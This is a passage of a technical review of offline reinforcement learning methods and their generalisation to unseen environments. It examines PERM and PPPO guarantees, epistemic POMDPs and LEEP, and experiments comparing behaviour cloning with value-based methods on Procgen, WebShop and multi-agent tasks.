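PERM has to keep n sets of value estimates while it compares policies. Pessimistic proximal policy optimisation (PPPO) instead goes through the environments one at a time. It starts with a policy that chooses uniformly among the actions. At each environment, it evaluates the current policy pessimistically, multiplies each action's probability by exp(αQ̂), and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here Q̂ is the action's estimated value and α is a small step size. PPPO returns one of its n successive policies, picked at random.

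Suppose PPPO trains on 100 environments that alternate between type v and type w, with the same estimates as before and the step size from the theory, α = 0.1. Action 2 gains 0.65 in every environment, while actions 1 and 3 each gain 0.99 in every other environment. The probability of action 2 rises from 1/3 to about 0.70. Averaged over all the policies PPPO might output, this probability is 0.52, which gives an expected return of 0.63. With 10,000 environments, the expected return is 0.73.

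### Too few environments or too little coverage

Let π* be the best single policy for the whole distribution of environments, and let the loss of a policy be its shortfall from π* in average return. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of PERM is at most

7 √(2 ln(6N/δ) / n) + (2/n) Σᵢ Σₕ E[Γᵢ(sₕ,aₕ)],

where the expectation follows π* through environment i, step by step. N measures the size of the policy class. It is the number of policies needed to have one close to every policy in the class, so for a finite class it is at most the number of policies.

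The first term depends on the number of environments that contributed data, not the number of recordings from each. With three environments, it is the same whether they contributed ten episodes or ten million. The second term depends on how well the data from each environment cover what π* does there, so adding environments with equally poor coverage does not reduce it. In the one-step case with 10,000 recordings per environment, the second term is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Halving it would take four times as many recordings in every environment.

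PERM needs data that cover π*, the best compromise across environments, rather than the best policy for each one. Data from specialist experts therefore suit it poorly, since those experts have little reason to demonstrate a compromise. In Wang and colleagues' example, the expert in w never takes action 2. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the theory requires, the three actions' true average rewards are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5. PERM estimates them as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 even with unlimited data, because it gives action 2 a value of 0 in w. So it chooses action 1 or 3, as a learner without labels would.

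For PPPO, the corresponding bound is

10 × [ √(H² ln|A| / n) + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₕ E[Γᵢ(sₕ,aₕ)] ],

where H is the number of steps in an episode and |A| the number of actions. It holds with probability at least 2/3.

### How many environments would be enough?

Wang and colleagues also calculate how much data would guarantee a loss of at most ε. For PERM, the number of environments must be at least

n = 392 ln(6N/δ) / ε².

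The scale of the returns needs to be checked before putting numbers into the bound. The algorithm allows a reward of up to 1 at each of the H steps, so a return can be as high as H. But the proof has no factor of H where it compares the average over n environments with the average over all of them. That is correct for returns between 0 and 1. For returns between 0 and 10, the first term of the bound should be about ten times as large, and keeping it at the same size would take about a hundred times as many environments.

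For returns between 0 and 1, a class of a million candidate policies, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 392 × 18.6 / 0.01, or about 729,000 environments. This is a modest case, since a small neural network can represent far more than a million policies. The figure is this high partly because the arithmetic is loose. An earlier line of the proof has a constant of 2 where the final bound has 7, and would give about 60,000. For PPPO, with ten steps, four actions and the same relative tolerance, the figure is about 55,000, but the guarantee holds only with probability 2/3.

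With the usual 200 Procgen levels, the first term of the PERM bound is 3.0, but no policy can lose more than 1. The formulas give a number of environments that suffices even in the worst case, and a real family may need far fewer. The first term could be much smaller if the environments resembled one another, and Wang and colleagues note that it can be made to depend on how much returns vary between environments. But practitioners cannot use the bounds as they stand to determine whether 200 levels are enough.

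For PERM in the linear case, the number of recordings required from each environment grows as d³H⁴/ε², where d is the number of features. The actual number is harder to calculate because the formula also contains a constant whose value the paper doesn't give.

There is little evidence that the methods have been tested in experiments. The preprint reports none, and the published abstract mentions none. An earlier workshop version, *Towards Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), claimed near-optimal policies "both theoretically and empirically", but the later abstract omits that phrase. The abstract of the first author's doctoral thesis, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, 2025), claims large improvements over earlier methods on Procgen, but the table of contents lists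 no experiments section in the chapter on this work.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Labels are the easiest requirement to relax, because rough labels are good enough if they put similar environments together. When there are too many environments to handle separately, Wang and colleagues let the user merge them into groups and treat each group as one average environment. This adds an error term for the difference between the groups and their members. In the one-step case, a group of only v environments adds no error, but a group with equal numbers of v and w brings back the misleading estimate of 0.99.

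The guarantees also require the training environments to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the test environments. Suppose v and w are equally common at test time but 80% of the training environments are of type v. PERM then scores action 1 at 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79 and action 2 at 0.65, so it chooses action 1, which averages 0.5 at test time. The same-distribution requirement excludes a robot that trains in simulation and then works in a real house, and Wang and colleagues leave relaxing it to future work. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, apply pessimism more directly to this kind of transfer by optimising a conservative estimate of performance in the target environment.

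All environments must start in the same state. This requirement is mostly a formality, because one can add a blank first state from which each environment moves to its real starting state, whatever the action. This works even for Procgen, where every level opens with a different screen.

A more serious problem arises after the blank state, because the new environment may contain states that no training environment had. Suppose there are a million environments, and each shows its own unique screen after the blank state. On each screen, one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, with no pattern from screen to screen. The best policy presses the right button on every screen and gets 1. A learner with perfect data from 10,000 of these environments still has no basis for choosing a button on a new screen, so it gets 0.5 on average there.

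PERM's bound accounts for this with a term for the logarithm of the number of policies. There are 2^1,000,000 ways to assign buttons to screens, so the logarithm is about 693,000, and the bound is useless until n is much larger than that. PPPO's bound has no term for the size of the policy class. With H = 2, two actions and n = 10,000, its first term is 0.17 and its second is negligible with good data, yet the true loss is about 0.5. The bound therefore cannot hold in general. The proof adds up terms from different environments as if π* visited the same states equally often in each, which is true if only the rewards differ but not if the dynamics do.

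Both methods are measured only against memoryless policies, which can use the current state and the step number but not what the agent saw earlier in the episode. In the T-maze, the step number is enough, since the agent can go right at the third step and left at the fifth. In most problems, a policy that remembered earlier observations could beat π*, and a small loss relative to π* would not show how much better such a policy could do.

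### Uncertainty about a context the agent can see

In the family with a million screens, the agent can see exactly which environment it is in, but it doesn't know what to do because it never learned what the screen it sees means. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) showed in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this kind of ignorance has the same effect as a hidden context.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which shows the right enclosure in every zoo. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so the policy with the highest training return always relies on the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better.

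The one-step example works the same way if each environment comes with a different picture that shows whether it is of type v or w. A policy that has memorised the training pictures earns 1 in training. If it interprets a proportion q of new pictures correctly, it earns q at test time, and action 2 is better whenever q is below 0.75. If the policy class is flexible enough, PERM would choose the memorising policy, since it maximises an average over the training environments. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this principle, which works well in supervised learning, can fail in reinforcement learning even when the test environments come from the training distribution. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for PERM, because the guarantee's first term is large exactly when there are few environments and many candidate policies.

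Ghosh and colleagues describe the problem as an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" means that the agent could have learned the hidden part from more data. Updating a prior distribution over MDPs on the training data D gives a posterior, P(M|D). Each M is a complete hypothesis about the rewards and dynamics in every context, including those not seen in training. An episode of the epistemic POMDP begins with a draw of M from the posterior. The agent acts in M until the episode ends, and it sees the state but not which M it is in.

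If the true MDP really does come from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this POMDP:

J_POMDP(π) = E[return of π in M | D].

Maximising return in the epistemic POMDP is therefore the best way to prepare for the test, given the data. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this also applies to offline learning, because a recorded dataset is consistent with several MDPs.

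The best policy under this uncertainty may be suboptimal in every individual environment. Action 2, for example, is not the best action in either v or w. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in one or even many of the possible MDPs can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy for the POMDP.

In an illustrative image classification task, the agent keeps guessing the label of a picture until it is right, and loses 1 point for every wrong guess. The image determines the label, so the best policy on the training data always gives the same answer to the same picture. On a new picture, such a policy may repeat a wrong answer until the episode ends, as an agent trained with deep Q-learning did.

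Suppose the data give a new picture a 0.6 probability of being a shirt, 0.3 of being a coat and 0.1 of being a dress. An agent that always answers "shirt" never finishes in 40% of cases. An agent that remembers its wrong answers and tries the next most likely label makes 0.5 mistakes on average. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and makes about 1.7 mistakes on average. In general, the best policy for an epistemic POMDP uses memory, and the best memoryless policy is random. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation, so adding the same amount everywhere may not help.

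Computing the posterior is rarely feasible for a large problem, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). They draw several random samples of the training levels, with replacement, and train one policy on each. They also penalise each policy for departing from a combined policy, which takes the highest probability that any policy gives each action and rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. An action therefore remains available on an unfamiliar screen even if only one policy gives it a high probability.

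Ghosh and colleagues used LEEP to train four linked policies on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games. On unseen levels, LEEP clearly outperformed PPO in maze, heist and dodgeball and matched it in bigfish. Four policies trained without the linking penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the improvement did not come only from using several policies. The gain in heist is the hardest to interpret without a random player's score, because Keshari's PPO agents did no better than chance on unseen levels of that game.

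These agents learned by playing, whereas an offline version of LEEP would have to estimate each policy's return from recorded data, again facing the problem of actions the data doesn't contain. It would also need environment labels, because the algorithm resamples whole levels. Resampling individual transitions from a merged dataset would produce several versions of the same average environment, and policies trained on them could all make the same mistake.

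## Imitation and value learning compared on unseen environments

In theory, missing environment labels can give behaviour cloning an advantage. Only experiments can show how large its advantage is in practice and where it comes from. Mediratta and colleagues ran the comparison of imitation and value learning that later studies respond to.

### Six methods on 200 levels

For each of the 16 Procgen games, a PPO agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The finished agent then played those levels again to produce the one million transitions in the expert dataset. Half of the mixed dataset comes from this agent and half from an earlier version that scored half as much, so its average return is about three quarters of the expert's.

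Six methods learned from each game's recordings: BC, BCQ, CQL, IQL, the Decision Transformer (DT) and a behaviour cloning transformer (BCT). DT and BCT both take the preceding states and actions as input, but only DT also takes future rewards. All the networks had about a million parameters.

The table summarises the published returns for each game. The percentages, which are for the expert data, compare a method's return with the average return in each game's expert dataset, averaged over the 16 games. The last two columns show the number of games in which each method had the highest return on unseen levels.

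| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels | Unseen as a share of training | Games led, expert data | Games led, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 92% | 64% | 69% | 12 | 9 |
| BCT | 79% | 45% | 57% | 0 | 1 |
| DT | 82% | 45% | 54% | 0 | 2 |
| BCQ | 66% | 45% | 68% | 0 | 1 |
| CQL | 69% | 50% | 73% | 1 | 2 |
| IQL | 78% | 52% | 67% | 3 | 1 |

Behaviour cloning has the highest average score on both kinds of level. Some of its leads are too small to mean much, such as 8.26 against DT's 8.08 in coinrun, but others are large. In miner it scored 7.85 on unseen levels, while the best value-based method scored 2.21.

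BC still beat all three value-based methods in 12 of the 16 games when trained on the mixed data, although such data should suit value learning, which can use the rewards to tell good play from bad. With both datasets, the exceptions were bigfish, bossfight, fruitbot and starpilot. After training on expert data, for example, IQL scored 22.9 on unseen levels of starpilot, and BC scored 17.7. None of these four games involves finding a way through a maze, but neither does plunder, where BC beat the value-based methods.

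PPO outperformed all six offline methods, but the comparison was unequal because PPO learned from 25 times as many transitions and collected them itself. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that PPO generalised better because of this wider experience.

A third kind of data consisted of samples from the complete log of a PPO agent's training, from its poor early episodes to its last. All six methods failed on it, with normalised scores near or below zero, even on the training levels and even with ten million transitions.

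### The same methods on a single level

To check their implementations, Mediratta and colleagues repeated the experiment with one level per game. They recorded 100,000 expert and 100,000 mixed-quality episodes on level 40, trained each method on them and tested it on the same level. They did the same with level 1. With mixed data on level 40, value learning matched or beat behaviour cloning in most games. On level 1, it matched or beat behaviour cloning in nine of the 16 games, with better returns in bigfish, fruitbot, heist and jumper.

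The games, code and method of generating the data were the same as before, so the weak results on 200 levels can't be due to value-learning code that doesn't work on Procgen.

However, the control changes both the number of levels and the amount of data per level. A million transitions spread over 200 levels is 5,000 per level, while the single-level datasets hold 100,000 whole episodes of one level. Value learning might do worse on 200 levels because it has to combine them, or because it has less data on each. Training on 5,000 transitions from a single level would separate these explanations. If BC also did better there, the small amount of data per level would be enough to explain its lead. Returns rose only slightly when Mediratta and colleagues used ten million transitions from the same 200 levels, which is some evidence against that explanation, but that dataset still has far less data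 per level than the control.

### Shopping instructions

In WebShop, the reward changes between environments because each instruction specifies a different product. Mediratta and colleagues trained BC, BCQ and CQL on 398 human demonstrations containing about 3,700 decisions. They left out IQL because the available actions change from page to page, and they left out the transformers because a single page can fill most of their context window.

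The two measures of performance are score and success rate. The score is ten times the average reward, which can be up to 10 and includes partial credit for products that meet some of the requirements. The success rate is the percentage of episodes that earn the full 10. The two measures can rank agents differently. An agent that always buys a product with a reward of 6 has a score of 60 and a success rate of zero, while one that earns 10 in half its episodes and nothing in the rest has a score of 50 and a success rate of 50%.

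BC had the highest score on both training and unseen instructions. BCQ had a slightly higher success rate than BC on the training instructions, but BC had the highest success rate on unseen ones. Mediratta and colleagues think BCQ buys only when its confidence is high, whereas BC also buys at lower confidence and collects partial credit.

With longer training, all three methods did much better on training instructions and worse on unseen ones. This is overfitting, so their ranking depends partly on when training stops.

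### A different ranking in multi-agent tasks

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about value learning. They used four simulated settings in which several agents have to cooperate:

- RWARE, where robots fetch shelves in a warehouse;
- LBF, where agents combine their strength to collect food;
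- Connector, where each agent draws a path to its target without blocking the others;
- SMAX, a simplified version of the battles in the game StarCraft.

There are 28 training tasks and 34 test tasks. Most test tasks are larger than any in the training data, so the agents have to extrapolate, unlike the agents in Procgen. In RWARE, for example, the training tasks have two to eight robots and the test tasks have 16 or 32.

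The data were recorded at regular intervals while an online agent learned each task, so they range from poor to expert play. The three methods share one network, Sable, and differ in their training loss. One uses behaviour cloning, another uses CQL, and the third, Oryx, learns values only from recorded actions, then gives more weight to the better actions when it copies them. The table shows returns on the test tasks as a fraction of the online agent's returns on the same tasks, with standard errors.

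| Method | RWARE | LBF | Connector | SMAX | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 0.587 ± 0.054 | 0.803 ± 0.026 | 0.852 ± 0.002 | 0.73 ± 0.012 | 0.752 ± 0.023 |
| CQL | 0.620 ± 0.066 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.668 ± 0.018 | 0.89 ± 0.027 | 0.697 ± 0.024 |
| BC | 0.415 ± 0.050 | 0.797 ± 0.030 | 0.775 ± 0.004 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.718 ± 0.027 |

A value-based method has the highest mean in every setting, but the lead over behaviour cloning is clear only in RWARE and Connector. In LBF and SMAX it is well within the error. Hidaoui and colleagues' conclusion that value-based methods consistently outperform behaviour cloning is therefore stronger than the table supports.

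The best method also varies by setting. CQL is the best in two settings and the worst in the other two, and its combined result is below BC's. Choosing the better of two value-based methods after seeing the results gives value learning an advantage. If all three methods were equally good and their order were random, a value-based method would still come first in all four settings about 20% of the time. Someone choosing a method in advance would do best with Oryx, but its combined lead over BC is only about one standard error, and it is far behind in SMAX.

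So value learning can beat imitation on unseen tasks, but not reliably. The two studies differ in their data, networks, losses and tasks, and any of these could explain the different rankings.

### Failure to learn or failure to transfer

On Procgen, the value-based methods seem to have had trouble learning even the training levels. In climber, where the recorded expert averages 8.53, BC earned 8.27 on the training levels, IQL 5.22 and CQL 1.89. On unseen levels, all three methods kept a similar share of their training return, between 67% and 73%.

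The transformers have a different problem, because they can do well on training levels and still do poorly on unseen ones. In miner, DT earned 11.42 on the training levels, close to BC's 12.36, but only 1.47 on unseen levels, where BC earned 7.85. There are exceptions to these averages, and CQL also transferred badly in miner, keeping 32% of its training return compared with BC's 64%.

Mediratta and colleagues suggest that value-based methods generalise worse than BC because they avoid actions they haven't seen in training, and so behave poorly in unfamiliar states. They think BC can pick the action that suits the most similar training state. This could explain why value-based methods do worse on new levels, but not why CQL earned 1.89 on levels in its training data.

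A policy can get a low return on training levels because it chooses badly in the recorded states, or because it chooses well there but fails due to state shift. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found a way to distinguish these causes. They trained IQL agents on six robot tasks, let them continue learning online, and compared their actions with an expert's in three sets of states: those in the training data, recorded states held out from training, and states the agent reached.

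In many of the tasks, only the errors in the third set fell as the agents improved. Park and colleagues infer that offline methods may already choose well in states like those in their data, and that performance often depends on how well the policy generalises to the states it meets when run. In further experiments, adding noise to the expert that produced the data generally helped, because the data covered more states even though the actions were worse.

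They tested agents in the same environment that supplied the data, so their results concern state shift, not environment shift. The same measurement would work on Procgen, where the PPO agents that recorded the data could supply the expert's choice in any state. If CQL disagrees with the expert in recorded states from the training levels, it has underfitted. If it agrees there but disagrees in the states it reaches itself, the cause is state shift.

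Park and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no new recordings. At each step of the test, the agent adjusts its action a little in the direction that raises the estimated value,

a ← a + β ∇ₐQ(s,a),

where β sets the size of the adjustment. A second version updates the policy itself on the states it meets during the test, while the Q-function stays fixed. Both improved returns in many of the eight tasks they tried.

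In a new environment, this helps only if the Q-function generalises better than the policy. Suppose the exit of the T-maze moves to the left and the agent can't see it. A Q-function learned in the old maze still assigns a value of 1 to turning right at the junction, so any adjustment based on it would favour the wrong turn.

### From good values to good actions

Even a perfect Q-function doesn't guarantee a good policy, because many methods use it only to decide how strongly to copy each recorded action. IQL usually does this by advantage-weighted regression, which weights each recorded action by exp(α(Q − V)). V is the estimated value of the state, and a larger α favours the better actions more strongly.

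In the four recorded T-maze episodes, this loses about 60% of the possible improvement over plain cloning, even though every value is correct. The example uses α = 3, which Mediratta and colleagues chose for IQL by tuning. Going right at J is worth 0.19 more than going left, so each of the four decisions to go right counts exp(3 × 0.19) = 1.77 times as much as each of the three to go left. The policy therefore goes right with probability 0.70. Its expected return is 0.75, compared with 0.71 for plain cloning and 0.81 for the best policy.

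A larger α would bring the policy closer to the best one in this maze. In large problems, however, a larger α makes a few recordings dominate the training, and Park and colleagues found that the policy then overfits.

To measure how much the method of deriving a policy from learned values matters, the study trained value functions and policies separately, varied the amount of data for each, and ran 15,488 experiments on eight tasks. It compared weighted copying with a method that directly seeks higher-value actions and adds a penalty for straying from the recordings. The direct method did better or about as well in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning algorithm. On a simulated walker, weighted copying scored 99 and the direct method 191, both using values from IQL. The choice between these two methods often mattered more than how the values were learned.

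This can explain only part of the Procgen results. Copying may have hurt IQL's performance, but BCQ and CQL, which instead choose actions by their estimated values, did worse than IQL on the training levels. The direct method also requires continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, so it would need changes to handle Procgen's 15 discrete actions.

How agents choose actions at test time may matter too. In heist, Keshari's PPO agents did far better when they sampled their actions than when they played greedily. In the same game, Mediratta and colleagues' BC agents earned 2.42 after training on expert data, while the three value-based methods earned between 0.44 and 0.58. If the BC agents sampled their actions, some of their advantage may come from randomness that helps an agent get unstuck. Running BC greedily and adding some randomness to the value-based policies would test this. BC's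 lead in heist is not evidence of skill, because Keshari's random player earned more than BC or any of the value-based methods.

### Expert-heavy data

Hidaoui and colleagues believe the rankings differ because expert recordings suit imitation, while value learning benefits from a mixture of good and bad behaviour. They mistakenly describe the earlier study as using only expert data, but it also included mixed Procgen data, and BC led there too. Of the Procgen datasets, the PPO training log is the most similar to their own recordings, and no method learned anything useful from it.

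Their results fit the explanation for CQL but not for value learning in general. CQL was the worst method in LBF and Connector, where the data consist largely of expert play, and the best in RWARE, where data quality varies most. Oryx also learns values, yet it had the highest mean in LBF and Connector.

They also trained all three methods on RWARE recordings from only the last third of the online agent's training, and separately on recordings from only the first two thirds. The later, better recordings raised returns on the training tasks but made little difference on the test tasks. The earlier, poorer recordings gave the worst results on both. A more precise test would raise the share of expert play from zero to 100%, with the tasks and the number of transitions fixed, to check whether the ranking of BC and the value-based methods changes.

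A small study, the bachelor's thesis *Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Geist, 2024), gives weak evidence against the explanation. It compared BC with SAC+BC, a value-based method that also keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. The agents learned from 40 layouts of a simple four-room maze, then had to find the goal in new ones. The two methods did about equally well on optimal data. On mixed data, which should have helped SAC+BC, it did worse than BC.

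This happened because one of the five SAC+BC runs failed almost completely, while the other four matched BC. The result on optimal data also depended on when training stopped. SAC+BC solved every training maze within 1,000 steps, but its average return on those mazes had dropped to 0.05 by step 50,000. Geist compared the methods at 20,000 steps, before most of that decline.

The choice of games can also affect the ranking. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses the same six methods as baselines for a new approach. Its data consist of a million transitions per game from random, medium and expert play on 200 Procgen levels. It lists coinrun, ninja, jumper, maze and caveflyer as test games, partly because offline methods had previously done badly in them. In Mediratta and colleagues' results, BC beat every value-based method in all five games on both datasets. An average over these games therefore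 leaves out the four games in which value learning won.

### Reward scales, batches and networks

A value learner trained on several tasks at once may perform poorly on those with small rewards. Suppose returns are around 20 in one warehouse and around 1 in another, and the Q-function is off by 10% in both. The squared errors are 4 and 0.01, so the first warehouse has 400 times as much influence on training. BC doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use rewards.

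Hidaoui and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the range of values into 51 bins and training the network to predict a distribution over them. This makes the loss less sensitive to the size of the rewards. In RWARE, using bins raised Oryx's return on test tasks by about 8% and made little difference to CQL. Without them, Oryx would still have earned about 0.54, well above BC's 0.415. Reward scales are an even less likely explanation for Procgen, where each agent learned a single game and the reward function is the same on every level.

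The composition of the training batches mattered more. Hidaoui and colleagues normally give every task an equal share of each batch. When they instead drew each batch from one randomly chosen task, the test returns of Oryx and CQL in RWARE fell by 37% on average. A drop of that size would put both below BC's result with balanced batches. They ran this test only on the two value-based methods, so it is unclear whether BC's returns would have fallen as far.

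The two studies also used different networks. Those in the multi-agent study had about six million parameters and learned from sequences of 20 steps, whereas the value-based Procgen agents had about one million and received only the current screen. A larger network might help value learning more than imitation, since value learning has to represent the value of every action and not just the expert's choice. But memory alone is not enough for good transfer, as BCT and DT also received earlier steps and transferred worst of all.

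### Labels and a decisive experiment

Value learning did well in Hidaoui and colleagues' multi-agent experiments even though the networks received no task labels, so missing labels don't always put it at a disadvantage. The agents could infer much about the task from the number of agents and from what had happened so far. Labels may add little in Procgen too, since its levels rarely look alike.

Whether missing level labels are the problem would be easy to check, because the name of each Procgen recording includes its level. A researcher could give the level number to IQL's value networks during training but not to its policy, so the policy would still work on new levels. If missing labels are the problem, returns should rise on both training and unseen levels.

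A larger experiment on the same recordings could distinguish between several explanations. It would add level labels, the binned value loss and a larger network to IQL in every combination, and compare the results with BC using the same networks. That makes eight versions of IQL, or 640 training runs across 16 games and five seeds. For each version, the researcher would compare the agent's actions with the PPO expert's in recorded states, in states the agent reaches on training levels, and in states it reaches on unseen levels. A change that fixes underfitting should reduce errors in the recorded states first. If errors fell there but stayed high on unseen levels, the remaining problem would be transfer, and better value learning on the training levels would not solve it.

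## The number of environments and the amount of data

An agent may play its training levels well and new levels badly. Experiments suggest that only some ways of adding data improve its performance in new environments.

### What "diverse data" can mean

Suppose a dataset holds recordings from n environments with contexts c₁, …, cₙ. Researchers may call it diverse because of

- the number of environments, n;
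- the variety of behaviour, which one can measure by counting the different actions recorded in each state;
- state coverage, the share of each environment's reachable states that appear in the data;
- the range of contexts, which for a measurable context is the distance between its lowest and highest recorded values.

Any of these can increase while the others stay the same. Suppose the floor of the T-maze is slippery, and the context is the probability that a move fails and leaves the agent where it was. In the original recordings, an expert always goes up, up, right in two mazes with slip probabilities of 0 and 0.1. The agent can start in A or L in both mazes, but every original recording starts in A.

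| Change to the dataset | Mazes | Actions per visited cell | Cells visited | Slip probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Add 98 mazes with slip probabilities between 0 and 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Add a player who sometimes turns back at B and J | 2 | 1.7 | 3 of 4 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Add expert episodes that start in L | 2 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Replace the maze that has a slip probability of 0.1 with one of 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0 to 0.5 |

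Diversity helps only if the training data vary in the ways that the test environments differ from them. For example, a dataset could include all four changes and still contain no maze with its exit on the left.

*Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes ExORL, a data collection method that can widen state coverage without adding environments. An agent explores without a reward, and researchers later label the data it collects with rewards for any task they choose. Ordinary off-policy algorithms trained on such data outperformed specialised offline methods.

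### More levels or more recordings

Mediratta and colleagues varied the number of environments and the number of transitions separately. In one experiment, every dataset contained a million expert transitions, collected from 200, 400, 800, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 Procgen levels. They used the same hyperparameters throughout and tested each policy on 100 levels that had contributed no data.

As the number of training levels increased, returns on unseen levels rose for all six methods, while returns on the training levels hardly changed. The generalisation gap shrank even though the average number of transitions per level fell from 5,000 with 200 levels to 10 with 100,000 levels.

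At the right-hand end of that scale, the number of levels in the pool may overstate how many appear in the dataset. If an average episode lasts 100 steps, a million transitions make up 10,000 episodes, which can come from at most 10,000 levels. Drawing a level at random for each episode would give about 6,300 different levels from a pool of 10,000, and about 9,500 from a pool of 100,000. A tenfold increase in the pool would then add only about 50% more levels to the dataset.

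The other experiment kept the 200 levels and raised the number of expert transitions from 1 million to 5 million and then 10 million. Returns on both training and unseen levels rose slightly, and the gap between them stayed almost constant. The larger runs used three passes through the data instead of early stopping, so their returns may be slightly lower than they could have been.

A simple model shows how both results can arise. Suppose there are 500 kinds of obstacle, each level contains one of them at random, and the agent fails whenever it meets a kind it has never seen. With 200 training levels, the chance that a new level contains an unfamiliar obstacle is (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰, or 67%. With 800 levels it is 20%, and with 1,000 it is 14%. With ten times as many recordings of the same 200 levels, the chance is still 67%. Similarly, one term in the bound for PERM shrinks only as environments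 are added.

Mediratta and colleagues also recorded ten episodes per level for 200 to 1,000 levels, so the total amount of data grew with the number of levels. The trend resembled the one with a fixed total, and they concluded that the amount of data per level does not affect generalisation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a fivefold range of levels, and it cannot hold for every amount of data per level, since a level with no data contributes nothing.

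The scaling test on WebShop does not separate the number of environments from the amount of data, because each additional episode may bring a new instruction. Scores rose substantially once the dataset reached 500 episodes, then levelled off, even at 10,000 episodes. The policy that generated the data may have limited the scores. All the episodes came from an imitation policy that scored 59.9 on test instructions, and a clone of that policy is unlikely to score much higher.

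### The levels or the teacher?

The level-count experiment has a confound. For each number of levels, Mediratta and colleagues trained a new PPO agent on those levels and used it to record the data. The agent that recorded the 100,000-level dataset had therefore trained on 100,000 levels, while the one that recorded the 200-level dataset had trained on only 200.

The number of levels a teacher agent trained on could matter a good deal to a clone that learns from its recordings. An agent that has memorised 200 levels can walk straight to each exit. An agent that faces a new level almost every time needs habits that work anywhere, such as backing out of dead ends. Its recordings would show those habits, so a clone trained on them might do better on new levels. But the clone learns only from what the teacher did on the recorded levels. If both teachers played those levels identically, the clone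 would learn the same thing from either.

One extra dataset per game would largely settle whether the improvement on new levels comes from the teacher or from the larger number of levels in the data. The PPO agent trained on 100,000 levels could record a million transitions on the original 200 levels. If a policy cloned from these recordings did as well on new levels as one cloned from the 100,000-level dataset, the teacher would explain the improvement. If it did no better than the original 200-level clone, the improvement would come from the additional levels.

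There is some indirect evidence that variety matters more than the teacher's skill. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) recorded an agent at three stages of its training to get data of different quality, and also varied the number and diversity of the recordings. In two Procgen games, ninja and climber, diversity mattered more than quality. But their agents also learned by playing, with the recordings as a head start or a supplement, so they did not depend on the recordings alone. The teacher's skill in the recorded levels is also distinct from practice on many levels, which is what changed in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment.

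### More tasks for teams of agents

Hidaoui and colleagues ran similar tests on their four multi-agent settings. They trained on one task, then on progressively more, and always tested on the same held-out tasks. Returns on those tasks improved by a factor of 3.2 on average.

The table gives the gain in each setting, averaged over the three methods. The returns with all training tasks are averages of the results in the previous section, as a fraction of the online agent's return. Dividing these returns by the gains gives only a rough estimate of the returns with a single training task, because the published gains are the largest found for any number of tasks.

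| Setting | Training tasks | Test tasks | Gain | Test return, all tasks | Test return, one task (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 8, with 2 to 8 robots | 12, with 16 or 32 robots | 5.4× | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| SMAX | 5, with 3 to 10 units a side | 7, with up to 13 against 15 | 3.2× | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Connector | 10, with 3 to 13 agents on grids up to 39×39 | 11, with 18 to 45 agents on grids up to 72×72 | 2.9× | 0.77 | 0.26 |
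| LBF | 5, with 2 to 5 agents on grids up to 16×16 | 4, with 3 to 8 agents on grids up to 17×17 | 1.3× | 0.72 | 0.55 |

The factor of 5.4 in RWARE is high largely because the starting point was very low. In absolute terms, the improvement there is about 0.44, less than in SMAX (0.57) or Connector (0.50). Of the 34 test tasks, 28 are larger than the training tasks, so most of these gains come from extrapolation. The other six are all in LBF and SMAX.

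Each added task also added recordings, so the larger amount of data alone might have explained the gains. To check this, Hidaoui and colleagues kept the RWARE tasks fixed and recorded more of each. For the full set of eight tasks, their datasets range from about 48 million to 246 million transitions. More transitions raised returns on the training tasks, but returns on the test tasks levelled off. The extra recordings are therefore unlikely to have caused the 5.4-fold gain.

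The result does not show whether the number of contexts or their range caused it. A new RWARE task may have more robots or a larger warehouse than the earlier ones, in which case it widens the range of contexts as well as adding to their number. Training on eight warehouses with two robots each, and then on eight with between two and eight robots each, would separate the two effects.

In RWARE, returns on the training tasks fell as the number of tasks grew, while returns on the test tasks rose almost without interruption. Both changes narrowed the generalisation gap, but only the rise in test returns counts as better generalisation. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute the fall in training returns to a network too small for so many complex tasks. Averaging may also explain part of the fall, because the training score covers one task at the start and eight at the end, and some of the eight may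 be harder to learn from recordings.

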